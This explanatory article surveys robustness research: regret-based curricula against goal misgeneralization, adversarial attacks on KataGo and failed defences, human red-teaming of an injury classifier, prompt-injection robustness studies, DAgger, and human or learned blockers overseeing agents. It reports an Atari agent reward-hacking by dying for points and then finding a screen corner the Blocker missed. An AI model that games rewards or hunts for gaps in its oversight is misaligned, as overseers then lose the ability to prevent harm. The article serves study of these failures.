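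The minimax regret team compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. The first, robust prioritized level replay, samples new levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores up to 4,096 high-regret levels for the agent to train on. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, so it can turn one rare, useful level into many similar ones.

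The researchers built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, based on earlier games by Langosco and colleagues. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, it usually lay on a dish that could be anywhere. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that kept collecting keys wasted time. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

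| Maze | Proxy goal | Share needed with domain randomization | Result of regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Most versions worked at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | Worked at lower shares with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization |

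Below these thresholds, the agents trained by domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish efficiently, so they had the skill but had learned the wrong goal. Regret-based selection usually helped in the way the theory predicts. An agent that ignored the cheese had high regret in levels where the cheese had moved, so the algorithm trained it on those levels far more often than the generator produced them.

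Longer training with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based training. *Cheese on a Dish* extended domain randomization from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With one distinguishing level in a thousand, the agents gradually stopped going for the empty dish, which fits Theorem 1, since more training should reduce ε. The lower the share of these levels, the less the extra training helped. Most regret-based methods had done better within 200 million steps, though each step took longer. A regret-based run in either cheese maze took about 80 minutes, twice as long as domain randomization, because the algorithm had to play extra levels to estimate regret.

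The share of varied training data needed depends on how easy the wrong goal is to learn, so these thresholds are not general rules. The 1% figure for the dish came from agents whose input contained six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which the researchers arranged to make the proxy easier to learn. With one copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly reliable at small shares. A developer who hasn't noticed the wrong goal cannot judge beforehand how easy it is to learn.

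### Where regret is hard to estimate

To calculate regret, an algorithm needs the best possible score in each level. In the cheese mazes, the researchers could work this out from the shortest path. In *Keys and Chests*, they had a computer check 21,600 possible collection orders per level. With these exact scores, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

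No such calculation is available for most real tasks, so the researchers also tested a practical estimate, which takes the best score the agent has ever achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. This works if the agent sometimes does well by luck. It seldom did in the distinguishing levels of *Keys and Chests*, because there were only three chests to find. Without a high score on record, the algorithm treated a poor score as the best possible and estimated the regret as small. ACCEL then filled its store with the wrong levels. Its ability to make many copies of a level seems to have worsened the problem, since ACCEL did worse than the simpler replay method.

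This failure is worrying because an agent that always pursues the proxy goal may never find the better result that would expose it. Estimating regret remains an active research problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) restates the ideal result, which holds if the rewards meet certain conditions. When teacher and student reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the student must be able to solve every solvable level. In the maze experiments, however, every regret-based method that relied on estimates fell short of that ideal when the share of distinguishing levels dropped below some threshold.

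Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopts this measure because exact regret is infeasible to compute in complex environments. Learnability may be less suited to correcting a wrong goal. If an agent runs past the coin every time, its success rate in that level is zero, so the level looks too hard to be worth practising. Nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization when the minimax regret paper appeared in 2025.

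### What the guarantee takes for granted

Both kinds of training can correct a wrong goal only if some levels distinguish it from the right one. When the ordinary generator never moved the cheese, the replay method had nothing useful to store. A version of ACCEL whose random changes could move the cheese succeeded even then. So designers don't need to know which proxy goal an agent will learn, but they have to let the relevant feature vary. In a maze, that means making one more object movable. The appointment scheduler that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic would have needed a simulator in which people sometimes want to avoid meeting in person, and its makers had no obvious reason to build one.

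The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes this, while acknowledging that reward functions can be wrong in such unusual cases. A designer who had only ever seen coins at the end of a level might have written a rule that rewards reaching the end. Selecting levels by regret would not correct this mistake, because it would measure regret against the mistaken rule, and an agent that stopped for the coin would appear to be pursuing the wrong goal.

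A person can sometimes supply the missing reward. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without giving it any reward there. Their proprietary algorithm compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then choose between them by looking at one typical picture for each. After further practice with the chosen goal, the agent picked up the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, picked it up in 65.4%.

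One human choice therefore helped considerably, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method also needed levels with moved coins to explore, and the right goal had to be among the candidates. Other methods have the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations, so nobody has to generate those situations in advance.

### Goals that change with the random seed

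If several goals fit the training reward equally well, small accidents can decide which one an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned the colour and not the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause of the agent's apparent preference for yellow. They first found that shrinking the game's images for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so poor picture quality may explain some of the preference. They built a simpler maze without this problem, which also cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them over 10 million rounds of the game.

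In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the sequence of training mazes. Most of the agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. When the line was green instead, many went for the line and others for the yellow gem, and most remained competent whichever they chose.

The likely explanation is that different agents learned to find the yellow line using different colour information. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green grids, so an agent could use either. Agents that relied on the red grid could not detect a green line properly and went for the gem, while those that relied on the green grid could detect both objects and tended to choose the line. The training reward favoured neither grid, and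 neither kind of agent had learned "yellow" or "line" as a person would understand them. This explanation is incomplete, because in a follow-up with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only about 56% of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line.

Training also produced rare goals. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line while remaining fully competent. A developer who trained and tested a single agent would be very unlikely to discover that this could happen. Even if they happened to train that particular agent, they would see nothing odd until a white gem appeared.

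These agents were tested in five-by-five mazes with pure colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek are careful about extending the result to large models. Nobody can afford to train a leading AI model hundreds of times, so repeating the experiment on one would be impractical. The study still gives a reason to test the exact version of a system that will be deployed, since a retrained copy with the same training score may have learned something different.

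### Earlier goals and the cost of variety

Many systems, including chatbots, are trained in several stages with different objectives. Adding the right situations at a late stage may not erase what an earlier one taught. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in mazes where agents learned to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Their main comparison covered 108 agents, 12 trained on one target and 96 on two in sequence. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects to choose between, many of which it had never seen.

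The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A simple ranking of objects was calculated for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs held back from the calculation, it correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents that had trained on a second target still tended to choose objects with features of the first, even when the second target had none of them. If the two targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the new features of the second target. For such pairs, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

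The effect of order appears limited. Brown and Young also used 298 agents to build a mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history, and a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well as the full one. They ran each training sequence only once, so chance differences like those Ramanauskas and Şimşek found could explain some individual cases. These agents also tended to rely more on shape than colour, the reverse of the earlier result with the yellow gem, which further suggests that the proxy an agent follows depends on details of the images and the network.

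Variety can also slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained small language models on artificial sentences, each combining one of 100 "facts" (pairs of symbols that belonged together) with one of 10 sentence patterns. They varied how many patterns each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping its total number of appearances roughly constant. They tested whether the models could complete the facts in patterns where they had not seen them.

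After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with an intermediate amount of variety did best, while those with the most variety still performed poorly even on familiar combinations. By 16,000 steps, the models with the most variety had caught up and overtaken those with little variety. In most set-ups, models that had seen each fact in only one or two patterns were almost perfect on the combinations they had seen in training, but never learned to complete the facts reliably in new patterns, however long they trained.

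These models were tiny and learned facts rather than goals, so the numbers do not carry over to CoinRun. But the robot hand also learned more slowly when its simulations varied more. In both cases, a developer who compares training runs too early, or only on familiar situations, may reject the more varied one just before it starts to do better.

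## Go programs trained against their own attackers

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which a person or program searches for situations where a system fails and the developers add those situations to its training. Like the regret-based choice of training levels, this concentrates practice on the system's weaknesses. But an opponent in a game creates new situations by playing, so developers don't have to decide in advance which features to vary.

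The board game Go should suit this method well. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules never change, a computer can play unlimited practice games, and the reward for winning is always correct. The main obstacle to full coverage is the number of possible positions, around 10^172.

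### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when this research began, learns by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves and another estimates its chance of winning. Before each move, it uses both to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human player.

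In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker started with random weights and played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. During its own search, the attacker could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would have lost almost every game to the full program, so the researchers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

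The first attacker used something close to a loophole, getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

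They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat ordinary KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, while surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group, which is easy even for an amateur. But it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. KataGo did better with more search, but even at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72% of games.

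The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs, but its strategy was simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Other people have used it to beat several other leading Go programs, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

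In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the ring attack already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the patched KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of the patched program and tried two other defences. One of these was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo.

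The other defence was to use a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's convolutional network builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network might have learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the researchers trained one from scratch by self-play until it reached professional level.

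All three did well against old attackers. The patched KataGo never lost to the original one, and the arms-race program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. The transformer lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, although it had never trained against any attack. Newly trained attackers did much better:

| Defended program | New attacker's method | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of defender's |
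|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
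| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the training of any older attacker the researchers started from. Someone who already has one needs much less computing. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo took only about 290 more days on a single graphics processor, under 1% of the computing used to train KataGo. The transformer's 467% is high because the transformer's own training was short. Adapting the original attacker to beat it took about three-quarters as much computing as training the transformer.

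The arms race also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the version from before the nine rounds won 66% of games against the version from after them.

### Why the patches did not generalize

Most of the new attackers still built rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the arrangement of stones inside it, but a person could answer all of these attacks by capturing the inner group. The defended programs had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle. In the arms race, each new defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the final attacker could beat every defender in the series.

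The training examples covered only some rings of stones. The program could interpolate between them, but the next attacker searched specifically for rings outside that range. Another attacker used no rings at all. It steered KataGo into giving away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

The transformer's defeat suggests that convolutional networks are not the root of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that evaluate positions as it does. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will attack it, so training does not correct the mistake.

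The design of the network may still affect how easy the mistake is to exploit. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on human games. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat it 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. But the researchers did not train a new attacker against it, and new attackers had defeated the other defences.

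The defenders may also have trained against too few attacks. Learning to resist any one attacker took little computing, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But producing that collection was difficult, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

### People searching for failures in a text filter

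Outside games, there is often no automatic way to tell whether a system has failed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore used people as the attackers in an experiment described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model added one sentence to each three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any addition that introduced an injury. The first classifier learned from about 166,000 human-labelled examples, most of them harmless.

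The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds. First, contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe. Next, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages to produce more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the successful attacks included, keeping the total number of examples the same.

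With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier was also better at catching attacks written against the earlier ones.

The researchers had hoped for a filter in which they could find no failures. They later said that they had fallen well short of this and that their first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage describing explicit injury that the classifier still rated as safe. They suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning signs of these particular attacks, as KataGo had learned particular rings.

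The researchers also blamed their own choices. The contractors had tried to get the lowest possible injury score, so most of their passages were borderline, which gave the classifier little practice with blatant ones. The team had updated the classifier only once during the final round, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. And the model was too small to learn much from the attacks. The filter rejected anything with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2%, including about a quarter of harmless continuations. At a threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks. The researchers therefore thought the project showed that robustness would not come easily, but gave little evidence of what a better-run attempt could achieve.

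### Whether larger models change the picture

Larger models might learn the general principle where small ones learn only the examples. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained for tasks such as spotting spam. An algorithm tried to change each model's answers by adding a short string of text to the input. Size alone did not reliably protect the models, and on the spam task one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size.

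Adversarial training worked much better. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. But at every model size, attacks succeeded more often if both attacker and defender doubled their computing. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually require less computing than attack if the trend continues well beyond the sizes in the study.

Larger models also generalized further. After training on strings at the end of a text, they resisted most attacks that placed the string slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

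*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a more precise estimate of what defence costs. Its researchers measured how much computing it took to bring a strong attack's success rate below 10%, and in spam filters of different sizes N the amount grew roughly as

defence compute ∝ N^0.60.

A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computing for defence. Its original training needs about ten times as much, if the data stay the same, so defence takes a falling share of the total, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This is encouraging for developers who know which attack to expect. When the researchers trained the models against a weaker attack instead, no model of any size reached the target.

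Image classifiers show a similar benefit from size. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the failure rate by about 13 percentage points. However, the tests used disturbances such as random noise and masks over part of the image, which, unlike KataGo's attackers, did not adapt to the model.

Developers can also give a model more computation while it is in use, as KataGo gets when it searches longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that letting OpenAI's reasoning models work longer on each answer often reduced an attack's success rate towards zero, with important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that the effect reversed if attackers could see the model's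 intermediate reasoning. More thinking time probably supplements robust training rather than replacing it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that the extra computation helps most in models that training has already made more robust.

The shortage of attacks that held back the Go researchers has eased for language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained by large-scale self-play to find attacks on other models. On a set of tasks absent from its training, the model succeeded more often than human testers at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads. But a more successful attacker does not always provide better training, since many rewordings of one trick may be no more useful than many similar rings in Go. *PIPETTE* (2026) trained AI agents against automated attackers and then tested them on attacks they had not seen before. It argues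 that training needs new attack strategies, and that existing methods for encouraging varied attacks do not measure whether a strategy is new.

KataGo's training site announced a new, larger network in April 2026. The win rates from 2024 do not show how well this network would play against a new attacker.

### What it is worth to make attacks harder

A defence can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. If attacks take longer or cost more, some attackers will give up, and the defender has more time to notice the others and respond. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the researchers, notes that the defended Go programs took more computing to beat than the original KataGo. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping.

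*IH-Challenge* (2026) reports similar evidence for a recent chatbot model. In the study, 127 paid testers tried to make two versions of GPT-5-Mini break instructions that should have taken priority, revising their attacks as they went. They succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original and 12% against a version with additional robustness training. They averaged 33 attempts per task against the original and 52 against the second version, even though the usual bounty for a successful attack was the same.

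How much this protects users depends on whether each attacker has to find an attack from scratch. The ring strategy took thousands of processor-days to discover, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to reproduce. Once someone publishes an attack like that, the difficulty of finding it no longer deters anyone, and the defender has to patch the system before others use it.

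Making attacks harder may also do little to prevent failures that occur without an attacker. Ziegler and colleagues tested their classifiers on ordinary story continuations, 2,447 of which contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few failures, the test could not have detected a modest improvement, but it found no evidence that three rounds of attacks made the classifier safer in normal use.

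## Human overseers who correct a learner while it acts

KataGo's attackers had to search for positions that its training had missed, but a system that learns by copying an expert can reach unfamiliar situations just by making small mistakes. Suppose a program learns to steer by imitating a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly all the examples show the road from there. If the program drifts slightly wide, it encounters a view of the road that the examples lack. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further out. The learner's own actions cause this distribution shift, so the problem gets worse as the task gets longer.

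Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart by copying a human expert in a racing game whose track floats in space. Giving the program more of the expert's laps did not stop the kart falling off, because the laps were all much alike and did little to show how to recover from a mistake.

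### Labelling the learner's own mistakes

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner's behaviour determines which situations go into the training data, and the expert supplies the right action for each:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains to imitate the recorded actions.
2. The learner performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken there.
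3. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

With one lap of training per round, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. The researchers also tried the method in Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so a learner that merely copied it often got stuck against one, with no example of what to do from there. DAgger collected examples from those positions, and its learners got free.

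The advantage also shows up in the mathematics. Suppose that a task lasts T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert's choice at a fraction ε of steps. If ε comes from states the expert visits, as in plain copying, using the learner instead of the expert adds a cost of at most

T²ε.

One T is there because the learner has T chances to slip, and the other because a single slip can spoil up to T steps. If ε comes from the states the learner itself visits, the added cost is at most

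uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The table works this out for an error rate of 1%, taking u = 1. Its third column gives the average for an invented learner that gets every step wrong after its first slip.

| Steps (T) | Limit for copying (T²ε) | Learner that never recovers | Limit with learner's own states (uTε) |
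|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

The kart's steering changed five times a second, so it took 100 steps in 20 seconds. Over 100 steps, the limit on failures for copying guarantees nothing, because it allows a failure at every step.

The better limit holds only under demanding conditions. The expert must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes. If a kart that leaves the track is out of the race, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger's own guarantee adds a constant to uTε and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. At least one policy must also be able to match the expert closely across all the collected states, or ε will not be small. Finally, the average performance over the rounds must approach that of the best fixed policy. The usual proofs of this assume a bowl-shaped (convex)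 loss function, which large neural networks generally lack, so for them the result is only a guide.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

DAgger corrects the learner's mistakes after they happen, which is acceptable for a kart in a game but not for a car among pedestrians. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn by reinforcement without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that a human overseer considers unacceptable even at the start of training.

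For the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. It replaced the overseer for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed. The researchers set its threshold for blocking low to avoid missing catastrophes, since needless blocks do little harm.

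Dying in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophes. Because the agent could avoid each one at the last moment, the overseer needed no skill at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with a person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
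| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking didn't appear to slow learning, and the Pong Blocker worked equally well on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths by a factor of fifty, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

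When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid the zone stopped getting examples of what happened there, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. Even an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once every hundred games, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently.

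### Why the Road Runner Blocker failed

In Road Runner, the agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment, because this sent it back to repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than on Level 2. The first version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this reward hacking, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The corner looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

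The agent found this gap through random exploration, and the extra points reinforced the behaviour. In effect, it was searching the Blocker for weaknesses, much as KataGo's attackers did with KataGo. A Blocker that passes its tests early in training can therefore fail later, because the agent it oversees keeps changing.

Mistakes in the human labels caused part of the problem. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, but the Blocker still could not be relied on to prevent every death.

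### How many hours of watching it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed, C, as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours.

The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the agent been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. This method therefore takes much more human time when the agent is safer. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues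 estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more of human time.

They suggested several ways to reduce the time a person must spend overseeing the agent, such as having the agent seek out catastrophes early in training, or calling the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. They added that a system for calling the person must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

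### Robots that learn from takeovers

Robot developers now use a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model to learn both from these takeovers and by reinforcement.

The robot first learns a task from demonstrations and then practises it. During some attempts, an operator takes control when the robot makes a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action improves this prediction by more than a set amount, the system labels it "positive", and otherwise "negative". The system can therefore label a bad grasp "negative" even when the failure it causes appears only later, for example when a coffee filter will not fit into the machine. The robot's model trains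 on both good and bad actions with their labels, and in use it receives "positive" as part of its instructions.

The final success rates were around 90% or higher for making espresso, assembling boxes, and folding T-shirts and shorts, but lower for folding a wider range of laundry. On espresso and the wider range of laundry, successes per hour more than doubled compared with the model that had learned from demonstrations, and failures fell by about half. Physical Intelligence's summary, *π*0.6* (2025), describes a larger gain for espresso, with the success rate itself more than doubling. If the final success rate for espresso was about 90%, it started near 80% if failures halved, but below 50% if the success rate more than doubled. Espresso-making improved substantially on either account, but it is unclear by how much.

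It is unclear how much of the improvement came from human corrections. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. For box assembly, each round combined 600 unsupervised attempts with 360 supervised ones. The success rate rose in both rounds, but the researchers did not report results for the same training without the supervised attempts. Amin and colleagues consider corrections useful mainly for fixing large mistakes. They say that taking over disrupts the robot's work, that even experts' corrections vary in quality, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

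*PathTime-VLA* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Robots that had learned from demonstrations and corrections completed 57 of 60 attempts at three tasks, including opening a microwave. Further training based on outcomes raised the total only to 58, but it cut the time for a successful attempt by roughly 40% to 50%.

Commercial robots also learn from takeovers. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes reports from two companies that use Physical Intelligence's models. Weave, whose robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, found that remote staff stepped in half as often per load once the general model's pretraining included Weave's data. Ultra's warehouse robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses data from these takeovers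 to improve the next version. The figures come from companies with products to sell, and Weave's comparison does not separate the effect of corrections from that of its other data.

### When the correction is no better than the mistake

Amin and colleagues labelled every human correction "positive". *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts their method for humanoid shop robots, does the same. This is reasonable only if people correct well, and recent evidence suggests they often don't.

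In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control oversaw simulated robots on three tasks, and tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. The researchers compared each correction with what the robot had been about to do, judging both by how well the task could go from there. The human action was better in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and the lower figure is little better than chance. A person who takes over can still rescue the task over many steps, but a robot that copies every step will learn some bad ones.

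*ROVE* (2026) treats human takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples. It cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method that treats the start of a takeover as a negative reward, so the robot learns that it had got into a bad situation even if the person corrected it clumsily.

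In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator sees the robot's planned motion and can step in before a mistake happens. Training then teaches the robot to prefer the operator's motion to the one it had planned from the same position. Robots trained this way made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots that learned from corrections made after mistakes.

All these methods still take a person's time. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes human corrections as hard to scale and proposes that AI coding agents build the correcting expert instead. Some kinds of correction may be difficult to make without a person. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues had people watch a robot fail and describe the problem in one sentence, which software turned into a small, lasting adjustment to the robot's movements. When a vision-language model watched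 the same failures and wrote the same kind of correction, it fixed none of them in up to ten attempts. The researchers gave the model only a simple prompt, so a better one might fix more. They suspect the people contributed a sense of when and how far to adjust the movement.

### Letting the system ask for help

A person could supervise many more robots if each one called for help only when it needed to. This approach already works to some extent for ordinary classifiers. Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend passing uncertain predictions to a person, for example when moderating an online forum, because this can make the results more accurate than the model's alone. But they warn that it cannot catch every error, and separately advise developers to have people look for inputs on which a model is confident and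 wrong.

Such inputs exist because a model's confidence does not measure how familiar the input is. Imagine a classifier that tells two species of fish apart by length. It trained on fish between 8 and 12 centimetres long, and it calculates the probability that a fish of length x belongs to the longer species as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 10)).

The classifier's answer is 88% for a 12-centimetre fish and 99.995% for a 20-centimetre fish of a third species. It is more confident about the second fish, even though its training data contained nothing like it, because the formula depends only on how far a fish lies from the boundary between the two known species. Neural networks use more complicated boundaries but often have the same fault, which *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) describes as well known.

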